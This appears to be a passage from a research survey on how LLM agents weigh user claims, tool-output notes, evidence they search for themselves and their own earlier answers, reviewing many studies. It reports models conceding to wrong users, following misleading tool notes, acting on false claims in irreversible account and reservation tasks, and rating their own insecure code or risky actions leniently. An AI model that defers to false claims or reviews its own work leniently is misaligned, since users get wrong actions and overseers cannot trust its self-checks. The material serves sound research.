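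Five of the seven models were more likely to concede when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. The user named the book without saying what was in it, and the models could not look it up. The books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the real titles could have used them to get better at telling when the user was right. Four models got worse at this instead. More forceful wording did little to increase concessions, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to concede.

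The researchers also tried instructing models to change an answer only for reasons that survive re-examination. This produced the same trade-off that Shapira and colleagues found. When the user claimed authority, the instruction cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut concessions to right users from 99% to 38%. Llama did get better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones with cited sources, while GPT-6 Luna conceded less often without getting better at making that distinction.

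A positive d′ doesn't prove that the model recognized a good correction, because d′ compares different questions. The questions a model gets wrong may be harder for it, and it may be less confident in its answers to them.

### When the agent has a record to consult

In a second experiment from *Correction or Manipulation?*, the same models worked as customer-support agents. Their policy allowed them to change an email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the models never made the change without valid verification, in 960 conversations each, although users applied largely the same kinds of pressure as in the question test. One of the five was Llama, which had given up nearly every right answer in that test. The main exception was Ministral 3B, which broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority.

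A clear rule and an official record can therefore protect even a very compliant model. But the rule specified which source to follow, so the agents didn't have to decide which one to believe.

In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) compared bad guidance from users with bad guidance from tools. They gave 11 models 197 tasks in which an agent operates simulated services over several turns. In some runs, the user's message included a plausible but false sentence about which operation would achieve the goal. In others, a tool's output included a note about a policy that conflicted with what the user wanted. An agent counted as complying if it carried out the suggested operation at least once in the same turn.

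Agents complied with 36.3% of the confident user statements, 27.7% of the hedged ones and 27.8% of the tool notes. The higher rate for confident user statements does not necessarily mean that users have more influence than tools. The researchers put tool notes only in turns where the agent could change data, while the user figures also cover turns in which it mostly looked things up. In addition, a tool note appeared only if the agent called the right function at the right moment. The published case counts add up to all 197 tasks, so the 27.8% probably includes runs in which the agent never saw the note.

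The results also varied by model. Qwen3 32B complied more often with tool notes (about 41%) than with confident user statements (34.5%), while ToolACE 2 8B complied more often with the user statements (47.2%) than with tool notes (32.0%). Following a user's suggestion about how to proceed is also not quite the same as believing a false fact, since an agent is supposed to do what its user asks.

The conflict is cleaner when the user states a fact and the agent's own search refutes it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, created such conflicts in requests for irreversible actions. They ran each request with and without a false claim from the user, and the search result always contained a number that contradicted the claim. For each of two kinds of request, the table gives one example and the average rates over 16 tasks.

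| Request | User's claim | What the search showed | Acted without the claim | Acted with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivate Maria Gonzalez's account | She is not assigned to any project | One project | 67% | 28% |
| Cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation | There is only one | One reservation, and a count of two | 65% | 78% |

The averages include only the agents that reliably acted when nothing was wrong (27 for the first kind of request and 18 for the second). The 39-point fall is far too large to be due to chance. The rise of about 12 points is less certain (95% interval 3 to 24), and across all 31 agents it was 7 points, which could be due to chance.

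Neither account of sycophancy predicts both results by itself. An agent acting only to please the user would go along with both claims, and one following only the stronger evidence would rely on the search result both times. The outcome seems to depend on whether the claim leads the agent to compare it with the record.

The claim about Maria Gonzalez concerns the record that the agent is about to change, and a field in that record shows whether it is true. The claim also seems to be the user's reason for thinking the action is safe. If the user hadn't made it, finding a project would give the agent no particular cause to worry, since the user may know about the project and want the account closed anyway, but given the claim, the project shows that the user is mistaken about something relevant. Agents looked up the details about three times as often when the user made a claim of this kind.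 When such a claim was true, stating it raised the rate of acting from 83% to 95%, so these claims made agents more selective rather than more cautious overall.

The user's claim that "there is only one" concerns a reservation the agent hasn't seen. The search has returned one reservation under the right name, which is all the agent needs to go ahead, and the claim seems to remove the remaining doubt. Agents opened the second reservation in only a fifth to a quarter of runs, whether or not the user made the claim. Some noticed the conflict and acted anyway. In 1,515 runs, agents acted without opening the second reservation. A keyword search found that about 295 of these runs mentioned the count, and about 265 of those also cited the user's "only one".

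Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check a claim against the record they will act on, but trust claims about other records unless those records are in view. In support, when the search listed both reservations in full, agents acted in only 33% of runs despite the user's claim. Moving the count onto the reservation itself made little difference, so its position in the search result was not the problem. But the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from other differences between the two kinds of request. For example, one project is enough to prove the user wrong about the account, whereas the reservation in view may still be the one the user meant.

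The newest models in the study did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra opened the second reservation every time and never canceled one without asking, even when the user insisted that there was only one. They also never acted on a false claim that a record was empty. But their caution depended on what the search tool returned. When it returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

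The users in this experiment stated their claim once, whereas in one task from *KC-Bench* (2026), a simulated user kept insisting on a phone number that the database had marked "Not in Use". Some models, including GPT-5.1, correctly concluded that the number had expired, but then gave in to the user and used it in a later tool call. *KC-Bench* reports this as a pattern of behavior and does not attribute it to preference training.

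A user's mistake can also affect what the agent finds. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 100 questions with false premises to each of several chatbots that could search for news. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at detecting the errors, accepted 20% of the premises, and GPT-5 accepted 64%. The chatbots then tended to search for material that fitted the user's version of events instead of checking whether the events had happened. The documents an agent finds this way can seem to confirm the user's claim, even though the claim guided the search.

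## Evidence the agent searches for itself

An agent with a search tool decides when to search, what to type, which results to open and when to stop. These choices could make a claim more persuasive in two ways. They affect which evidence the agent sees, and they might also affect how much weight it gives that evidence. Only the second effect would mean that the agent trusts a claim more because it found the claim itself.

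*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) uses a simple game to measure separately how well a player chooses evidence and how well it uses that evidence. Each round, the player presses one of four buttons and sees red or green. One button gives red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and after 2 to 15 presses the player has to name the unusual one. The researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have been right after the same presses. The gap in accuracy between the player and this reasoner measures how much the player lost by using its evidence poorly, and the gap between this reasoner and a near-optimal player measures how much it lost by choosing its evidence poorly.

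Language models differed greatly in how well they used evidence, and longer reasoning improved their use of evidence much more than their choice of which buttons to press. The best models equaled or beat people at drawing conclusions, but the best quarter of the human players chose better buttons. The game didn't test whether a model gives extra weight to evidence from presses it chose. Testing that would require another condition, in which the model sees another player's presses before naming the button.

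### Searching for a suspected answer

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) had agents answer hard research questions by searching a fixed library, and checked whether the key information in each query had first appeared in a retrieved document or in the model's own reasoning. For every model, more than half of the queries started from its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, that evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within three rounds less than a third of the time.

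Searching for a guess is often sensible because it is the quickest way to check it, but it complicates comparisons between claims an agent finds and claims it is told. A page that agrees with what the agent already suspected would have been easy to believe however the agent received it. Claims that agents find may therefore seem more persuasive only because agents search for things they half believe.

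The researchers also removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search tool available. Without any tools, six models had answered 26.1% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When they could search the remaining documents, that share fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5's share fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes this to agents guessing from memory and searching mainly to confirm the guess. That explains why they searched for the wrong things, but agents that trusted their memory should also have kept their right answers when the search failed. These agents gave up many of their right answers, so their own failed searches influenced them considerably. Some of that may be reasonable, because failing to find support for a claim is weak evidence against it. The scores don't show whether the agents adopted wrong answers from the remaining documents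 or gave no answer.

To test search without help from memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts less than 90 days old. No model got more than 2% right without tools. With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their scores on BrowseComp, an older set of hard search questions. People solved about the same share of both sets. Agents can therefore use claims they could not have guessed, though less well than their BrowseComp scores suggest.

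### When the results arrive

A document can also affect the answer by shaping the agent's next query. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) points out that a document that doesn't answer the question may supply the term that makes the next search succeed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, tested how much this effect depends on timing. Many agents run several searches at once and act before all the results are back, so the fastest result can influence the next search.

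They gave agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna six documents per question, in eight orders, and withheld one document that the answer required. The agent could make one search to find it. In one condition it decided what to search for after two documents arrived, and in another after all six. One question compared the dates on which two film directors had died. In a run where a page naming the director K. Subash came early, the agent searched for his biography and found the date. In another run the name came later, and the agent used its only search to find out who the director was.

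They measured how much two searches differed by the Jaccard distance between the sets of documents they returned:

distance = 1 − (documents in both sets ÷ documents in either set)

If two searches return five documents each and share three, the distance is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. To allow for chance, the researchers ran each order twice and subtracted the average distance between same-order runs from the average distance between different-order runs. After two arrivals, the difference was 11.6 to 23.8 percentage points across eight combinations of model and task. After six arrivals, it was close to zero.

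The excess came from which documents the agent had when it wrote its query, and the order in which it read them had little effect. When Ren and colleagues showed the two early documents together in a fixed order, the excess barely changed (21.7 points instead of 21.6 on one task).

The effect also persisted after all six documents had arrived, when agents that had searched early still differed by 5.5 to 14.7 points in what they would have searched for next. With a second search allowed, GPT-5.6 Luna's total collection of documents still depended more on arrival order if it had searched early, by 8 points. The agent's choices affect which evidence it sees, and this can happen without any extra trust in the documents it finds. Searching early had mixed effects on accuracy. With one search, waiting for all six documents raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 30 points on the comparison questions, but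 with two searches, Luna was slightly more accurate when it started early (43.6% against 40.9%).

### Which result comes first

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) followed agents from their queries to their final answers. They built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with one question and 19 to 29 very short documents. A program invented the names and dates, so models couldn't answer from memory, and the researchers knew which answer each document supported.

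Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Z.AI and MiniMax ran in the same loop with two tools. A search tool returned up to three documents, each with a title and a nine-word snippet, and a reading tool opened one document in full. Each call used part of a fixed budget.

One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results contained a document naming Ines Ashdown, the right answer, a misleading one naming Maren Morrow, and an irrelevant one. Xiao and Yu ran every model twice in each of 200 worlds, once with the misleading document at the top of the results and once with the correct one at the top. The agent could make three calls, so if it searched once, it could open two documents.

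Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by between 7.6 points (GLM-5) and 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). The increase was statistically clear in nine models, but Claude Fable 5 returned too many empty responses to show whether its rate rose or fell. GLM-5's increase was small partly because it declined to choose an answer in 89% of runs, which Xiao and Yu counted as not adopting the wrong answer.

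They also gave the models no tools and put all five relevant documents in the prompt, again with either a misleading or a correct one first. Nine of the ten models showed no detectable effect of order. The exception, Qwen3-Next, showed an effect of 7.5 points.

Differences in what the models could read may explain why agents seemed to give special weight to the first thing they found. An agent that searched saw only snippets until it opened a document, while a model with supplied evidence had every document in full. The snippets alone could mislead, since they often broke off just after the director's first name. Opening a document also used one of three calls, so the first result was more likely to be read.

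When the misleading document came first in the results, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those runs, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the other 142. The order of results seems to have affected Opus mainly by changing what it read.

Some models gave the wrong answer even after reading the right document. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 69% of 193 such runs, and MiniMax in 66% of 181. This looks more like a difference in how much weight the models gave the evidence, but the balance of evidence also differed between the conditions. The first page of results had one document on each side, so an agent that read both had little besides their order to help it choose. The supplied evidence had three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, which made the choice much easier. In 400 runs with supplied evidence, GLM-5 never adopted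 the wrong answer and GPT-5.6 Luna did so twice, so an effect of order could hardly have shown up.

The supplied-evidence runs also came from an earlier round of testing, and the remaining documents were in a different random order each time. Xiao and Yu say that their comparison concerns the whole setting in which agents acquire evidence, and that the result can't be attributed to one component. The comparison shows that an agent doing its own searching is easier to mislead through the order of results, but not that choosing to search makes the agent more trusting.

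### Starting from a wrong hypothesis

Xiao and Yu's next experiment comes closer to separating the evidence an agent sees from the weight it gives that evidence. In another 200 worlds, each of two answers had three documents supporting it. Firsthand records from the time supported the right answer and later records supported the wrong one, so a careful reader had a reason to prefer the right answer. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong answer, said they weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

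The suggestion lowered accuracy in six of the nine models with usable results. The table shows how often each of the six opened at least one document against the suggested answer, and how often it then still gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Opened opposing evidence, without and with the suggestion | Wrong after opening it, without and with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 76% and 21% | 19% and 12% |
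| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 76% and 33% | 1% and 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 58% and 26% | 2% and 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 75% and 68% | 23% and 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | 76% and 74% | 1% and 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | 75% and 74% | 5% and 18% |

The two GPT models lost accuracy because they stopped finding the opposing evidence. When they opened it, they handled it as well as before. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14%. Because the search tool matched keywords, it mostly returned documents containing that name. This could happen to an agent with no bias in how it weighs evidence. Qwen3-Next's search results usually included opposing documents, but the model opened them less often.

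GLM-5 and Haiku opened opposing evidence about as often as before but were more likely to give the wrong answer. This looks like a change in how they weighed the evidence. However, the hypothesis came from the user, so the models may have been deferring to the user rather than sticking to a line of inquiry. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

An agent's own hypothesis would be a better test of ownership. Xiao and Yu also told models to state an initial hypothesis before searching, without suggesting one. Accuracy changed by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain was statistically clear. The models' own guesses therefore harmed accuracy much less than the user's wrong suggestion did. But the comparison is uneven, because the user's suggestion always named the wrong candidate in the documents. The models had no information about the invented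 world when they guessed, so their guesses probably rarely matched either candidate.

Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis helped most of the models that had lost accuracy. Sol's accuracy rose 40 points, and it opened far more opposing evidence. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30 points although it opened hardly any more, so the instruction seems to have changed how it judged what it read. MiniMax opened opposing evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, so getting an agent to read both sides is not enough if it misjudges the evidence.

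### Work credited to the agent or to someone else

Xiao and Yu tested ownership more directly. Answering their question required following a chain of four documents, and a second chain did not lead to the answer. Before the agent began, they wrote ten search steps along the second chain into its record, then measured how often it switched to the first.

All nine models in this comparison switched every time when they had no history. Qwen3-Next switched only 23.5% of the time after ten dead-end steps, but 87% of the time after ten equally long steps through irrelevant documents, so the dead end reduced its switching much more than the length of the history did. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant steps, and MiniMax was unaffected.

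To test whether it mattered whose work this was, the researchers put a summary of the same steps above the question. One version began with "Here is the work you have done so far on this question", and the other credited the steps to a previous assistant. No model's switching rate differed detectably between the two versions, and for eight of the ten models, the data ruled out a difference larger than 5 points in either direction. Qwen switched 8 points less often when the work was credited to another assistant. Attachment to its own work would have produced the opposite result, and the difference could be chance.

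This is the cleanest evidence on ownership so far, since only the attribution changed. But the experiment measured whether agents persisted with a search, not whether they believed a claim. Most models also had little room to show an effect, because all except Qwen switched at least 82% of the time even when the dead-end steps were written as their own tool calls.

Xiao and Yu also rigged the first five pages of results so that agents would reach the dead end through their own searches. Many agents stopped before reaching an ordinary page. Of those that continued, between 49% (Haiku) and 99% (MiniMax) switched. The agents that continued may have been the ones most willing to change direction, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for prewritten histories.

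### Learning from chosen and unchosen outcomes

An older experiment did find that a model learned differently when choices were presented as its own. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, play slot machines described in text. The prompt listed earlier results, some beginning "you played Machine H" and others "someone else played Machine H".

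To describe the model's learning, they fitted a standard formula to its choices:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

The learning rate α determines how far an outcome moves the expectation. Schubert and colleagues allowed separate rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. For machines the model had chosen, the rate was 0.35 for better outcomes and 0.08 for worse ones. An expectation of 0 points would therefore rise to 0.35 after a win of 1 but fall only to −0.08 after a loss of 1. For machines that someone else had played, a single rate fitted better, so the asymmetry disappeared when the prompt implied no agency. The task was adapted from Chambon and colleagues, who had found the same pattern in people in 2020.

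If this carried over to search, an agent would give more weight to results that suggested it had chosen its query well and less to results that suggested it had chosen badly. It would not necessarily trust evidence more just because it had found it.

The result may be only weak evidence about agency. According to the prompt, only the model's own plays would count towards its score, so the two kinds of outcome differed in stakes as well as in who made the choice. Schubert and colleagues also found the asymmetry in small networks they had trained specifically to do well at these tasks, which suggests it may be a good strategy in such games.

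The method can also create an apparent bias. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated an unbiased Bayesian learner on a similar task with two machines. Such a learner adjusts its estimates less as evidence accumulates, but the usual formula assumes constant learning rates. When Godara fitted the formula to the learner's choices, the results showed a bias towards good news that the learner did not have. This problem applies to the human studies as well as the one with Claude.

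No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between own and others' choices on a newer model. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that when a patient's data changed strongly, models revised their estimates proportionally more for worsening evidence than for matched improving evidence in 67% of cases, and less in 27%, but it did not examine the effect of who gathered the evidence. For current models, the closest evidence on agency is Xiao and Yu's comparison of credited work, which found no effect.

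### People who search and people who see results

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested people on something closer to the question about agents. In the study, 560 Americans saw nine questions with answers from language models. A third of the answers were true, a third contained a minor error and a third a major one. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third group ran the search themselves, starting from an editable query already typed into the search bar. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy, and their confidence in that rating, from 1 to 5.

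| Rating | No search results | Shown results | Searched themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of true answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of answers with a minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy of answers with a major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence about true answers | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence about answers with a minor error | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence about answers with a major error | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

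Searching helped people spot false answers as much as being shown results did. Only searching raised their ratings of true answers, which were 0.17 points higher than the ratings from people who were shown results. Searching also made people more confident, with a clear effect for true answers and for answers with major errors.

Nahar and colleagues checked the pages and found that about 91% of the result sets contained a correct answer in both groups, so the extra belief in true answers did not come from obviously better results. But the people who searched could open the links, while the others saw only screenshots. The people who were shown results may also have thought that the language model had picked them to support its own answer, and Nahar and colleagues suggest that this made them suspicious. In that case, the gap between the groups would reflect distrust of the language model more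 than trust in one's own search.

People can feel more confident after searching without being any better at detecting errors, so a study that measured only an agent's stated confidence would not show whether the agent relied on what it found.

### The missing experiment

No study has yet taken the text an agent found through a search it chose to make and supplied that same text directly to another copy of the model. Yang and colleagues' web-search comparison came close, but the pages differed between conditions.

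Animal psychologists solved a similar problem with the yoked design. In the classic version, one dog could end a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks but had no control over them. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) used this design to train two copies of a small language model. One copy received rewards that depended on its answers, and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. The copy with control later learned a new task faster.

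The experiment tested training, so it isn't direct evidence about search, but it shows why matching what both copies receive isn't enough. The copy with control had also come to give different answers, and practicing those answers could explain part of its advantage. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers, and the advantage remained. For the same reason, a search experiment needs to match the agent's queries as well as the results it gets.

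*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) shows how to isolate the effect of confidence scores using stored searches. The researchers recorded a model's answer and confidence after each piece of evidence, then replayed the same recordings to two control programs that received different confidence scores, so any difference in what the programs did had to come from the scores.

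To test whether discovery affects trust, the experimenter can extend the replay described earlier. The agent searches freely and gets results that include a planted claim, and the experimenter saves its queries and reasoning along with those results. Fresh copies of the same model would then answer from four versions of this record.

| Version | What the model reads before answering |
|---|---|
| Original search | The saved record, with every query and result in its original message |
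| Own work as text | The same words in a user message, introduced as the model's earlier work |
| Another's work as text | The same words in a user message, introduced as another assistant's work |
| Documents only | The same snippets and documents in the same order, without the queries or reasoning |

Comparing the original search with the model's own work presented as text measures the effect of the message format, which seems small for web search. Comparing the two text versions measures the effect of ownership, as in Xiao and Yu's test, but with belief in a claim as the outcome. The documents-only version shows how much the agent's own words contribute. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) also leaves out queries and reasoning when it scores how useful retrieved documents were, because an agent can hint at an answer in its notes even when the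 search has found nothing.

A fifth version would contain documents from a standard query that the agent didn't write. The whole advantage of searching over being handed standard results then splits into two parts. If A is the adoption rate of the planted claim,

A(original search) − A(standard documents) = [A(documents only) − A(standard documents)] + [A(original search) − A(documents only)]

The first bracket is the effect of seeing different evidence, and the second is the effect of everything else about having searched. Suppose the rates were 60% for the original search, 57% for its documents alone and 45% for standard documents. The original search would then have a 15-point advantage over standard documents, with 12 points coming from the documents the agent found and at most 3 from the agent having found them itself.

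The copies should all have the same tools when they answer. Open-weight models would be easier to start with, because the experimenter can save their full reasoning. Some commercial models may reject a replayed search. Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked invented tool histories, so Xiao and Yu had to leave the model out of their dead-end comparison.

The planted claim should be true in half of the worlds, to show whether any extra trust makes agents more accurate or only more credulous. The experimenter should also record the agent's first guess and analyze claims that agree with it separately from claims that contradict it. If agents learn from searches as Claude v1.3 seemed to learn from slot machines, finding a claim themselves would make them trust it more when it agrees with their first guess and less when it contradicts that guess, and averaging the two cases could hide the effect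 entirely.

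## The agent's own earlier answers and stored notes

An agent can also come across a claim that it produced itself. Its earlier answer may still be in the conversation, or a search may return a conclusion that it saved to a memory store or a file. The agent now has only the text of the claim, which may not show whether it checked anything before making it.

### How a guess becomes a finding

Suppose a user asks when the Alder Street bridge opened, and the agent answers "Probably 1932, but I haven't checked." At the end of the session, a program summarizes the conversation and saves "The Alder Street bridge opened in 1932" to the agent's memory. A month later, the user asks for a timeline of the city's bridges. The agent searches its memory and gets that sentence back in a tool message. The sentence omits the "probably" and the fact that the agent hadn't checked the date, so the agent puts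 1932 in the timeline as an established fact.

Agents sometimes guess when they could check. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) describes a Qwen model that made claims its evidence didn't support, although its instructions forbade guessing and a single tool call would have settled the question. When Bronder supplied a tool response that settled it, the model corrected all 33 claims tested. A Gemma 4 model in the same study called the tool first every time.

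The odds formula shows what goes wrong when the agent reads its note as a finding. Let C be the claim, E what the model remembers from training about the bridge, and N the note:

odds of C given E and N = prior odds × [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)] × [P(N | C, E) ÷ P(N | not C, E)]

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the model's faint memory multiplies them by 6. The odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6, which is roughly what "probably" meant. The agent wrote the note only because of that memory, so given the memory, it would have written the same note whether or not the bridge opened in 1932. The last factor is therefore 1, and the note should leave the probability at 0.6.

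If the agent treats the note as a separate source, as reliable as its own memory, it multiplies the odds by 6 again and reaches a probability of 0.9. If it saves that conclusion and counts it again in a third session, it reaches 0.98 without having learned anything new about the bridge.

A note should count as separate evidence when it preserves evidence the agent no longer has. If the agent read a date in a city archive during the first session, the note might be the only remaining record of what it read there, and the agent should count it once. But the saved sentence would look the same whether or not the agent had read the date in the archive.

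### Replaying a model's own mistake

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested the simplest case, in which the earlier answer is still in the conversation. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 hard research questions and a fixed library of about 100,000 documents. Four open-weight models first answered every question without documents. When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers put that answer into a new conversation and asked the same question again.

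The mistake appeared in one of three wordings. Two came from the assistant earlier in the conversation, one hedged ("My best guess is ... but I'm not sure") and one confident ("The answer is ..."). The third came from a user who was "certain" of the answer and added "Please confirm it." For comparison, the models also responded without an earlier answer in the conversation.

The researchers varied the evidence separately from the wording. A model received no documents, unhelpful documents on the topic, relevant documents without the answer, or passages that contained the answer. Each model saw the same passages in the same order under every wording. The researchers collected one response in each of 26,665 conditions, which covered 709 questions.

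The model had produced the mistake from its own knowledge, so seeing it again gave the model no new evidence. A careful reasoner would have answered as if the mistake weren't there. The table shows how the models answered.

| | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron | Gemma 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a hedged mistake, unhelpful documents | 15.8% | 64.0% | 30.9% | 41.3% |
| Repeated a confident mistake, unhelpful documents | 37.9% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 63.0% |
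| Repeated a confident mistake, answer in the documents | 2.1% | 27.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy change from a confident mistake, answer in the documents | 0.0 points | −16.1 points | −1.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Accuracy change from an insisting user, answer in the documents | −3.5 points | −32.9 points | −2.4 points | −12.6 points |

With unhelpful documents, the models would have repeated some of these mistakes anyway, since they had already made them once. But that doesn't fully explain Gemma's results. In 383 cases, Gemma declined to answer when it had only unhelpful documents and no earlier answer. When the conversation also included its own confident mistake, it repeated that mistake in 160 of those cases. Some of these changes could be chance, but Gemma apparently gave a guess considerably more weight just because it was in the conversation.

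When the passages contained the answer, an earlier mistake had almost no effect on three of the four models, but Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. These passages were up to 3,000 words long and did not necessarily prove the answer. In a smaller test on nine questions, with short excerpts chosen to settle each one, Nemotron never repeated its mistake. Its earlier answer seems to have mattered mainly when the evidence was harder to interpret.

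The insisting user did more damage than the confident assistant, but this doesn't show that models trust users more than themselves. The user's version also expressed more certainty, asked for confirmation, and appeared in the same message as the question and the documents. The request for confirmation probably mattered for gpt-oss. On questions it had answered correctly without the mistake, it declined to answer 34 times when the user insisted and adopted the mistake only 19 times. A model asked to confirm something false may reply that it can't, which the researchers counted as declining to answer.

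Pagadala and colleagues matched the wording in a separate test, in which two of the models searched for evidence themselves. Moving the assistant's hedged sentence word for word into the user's message left the average adoption rate unchanged (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −6.0 to +6.0). Qwen3.5 adopted the mistake 7 points more often when it came from the user, and Nemotron 7 points less often. When the user instead wrote "My own guess is", adoption was 7 points higher than with the assistant's sentence. So a small change in wording affected the average at least as much as the change of speaker.

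### When the agent has to find the correction

In the search runs, an agent saw five results at a time, each with a title and a short preview, and could choose which pages to open. When its earlier wrong answer was in the conversation, Qwen3.5 gave that answer to 10% of 100 questions, compared with 2% when it wasn't. For Nemotron, the share rose from 3% to 21%. Accuracy fell from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 but rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. Both agents usually failed even without the earlier answer, so the repeated mistakes must have largely replaced other failures.

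Qwen3.5 repeated the mistake in ten of its answers. In eight of these runs, a page containing the right answer had appeared in the search results, but the agent had opened it in only three of the eight. Nemotron repeated the mistake in 21 runs, and no page with the right answer had appeared in any of them. As with the GPT models that Xiao and Yu tested, an agent can repeat a mistake because it never reads anything that contradicts it.

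Better search results helped less than one might expect. Showing 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer pages found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to +6.0). In separate runs on 26 selected questions, the researchers put an answer page at the top of the agent's first list of results, but the agents still opened a page that settled the question in only 36% to 46% of runs.

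Putting the decisive passage in the agent's instructions worked much better. Compared with an unhelpful passage in the same place, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less because in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached its 20-round limit and returned no answer, even though it had the passage from the start. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct.

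### Whether it matters whose answer it is

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for an effect of ownership. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also either included advice that agreed or disagreed with the first answer, or left advice out.

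Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. In the runs without advice, the model received no new information, so its confidence should have stayed the same. It stayed the same when the first answer was hidden, but when the answer was visible, the model's confidence was 0.21 higher than an ideal reasoner's, which is a direct measurement of the double counting in the bridge example.

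The researchers then showed the same first answer but told Gemma that a different language model had given it. The effect disappeared. Gemma changed its answer in 31.3% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Under the odds formula, another model's answer should have more influence than Gemma's own, because only the other model's answer could be new evidence. Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. On a very easy task, when the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, it usually corrected the error.

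This result seems to conflict with Xiao and Yu's finding that agents persisted with a line of search about equally whether the prompt credited it to them or to another assistant, but the two experiments measured different things. Gemma was guessing latitudes with little to go on besides its first answer, while Xiao and Yu's agents could keep looking for documents. *From Inertia to Objectivity (2026)* did find a difference when it gave six models identical search results, either as the outcome of the model's own action or as something it merely observed. The framing sometimes changed whether a model judged that another search was needed, which the paper attributes to ownership of the earlier action.

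In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether models judge their own work leniently. They had models rate code and risky actions, such as forwarding confidential emails, that appeared either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's turn of a new conversation.

Across ten models, ratings were often more favorable when the work appeared in the model's own turn. In one setting, this made models five times more likely to approve insecure code. In the coding test, the chance that a model rated working code above broken code fell from 99% to 92%, mostly because it rated its own broken code too highly. Letting one model reason more did not consistently help.

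Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and average ratings typically changed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. In the coding tests, placing another model's code in the assistant's turn also had much less effect. Models were most lenient when they had actually written the code and it was still in their own turn. A developer who tests a model's self-review on code from elsewhere could therefore overestimate how well the model reviews its own work.

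Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that stating who made a selection can also affect how models rate it. They had ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, so that writing style couldn't reveal whose selection it was. The models then rated one another's choices. Without labels, models showed no general preference for their own selections after the researchers accounted for quality and each judge's strictness.

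Models scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model". The true author made no difference. Six of the ten models raised scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "another language model" label. GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the latter, so part of the gap is a penalty for work credited to another model. In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

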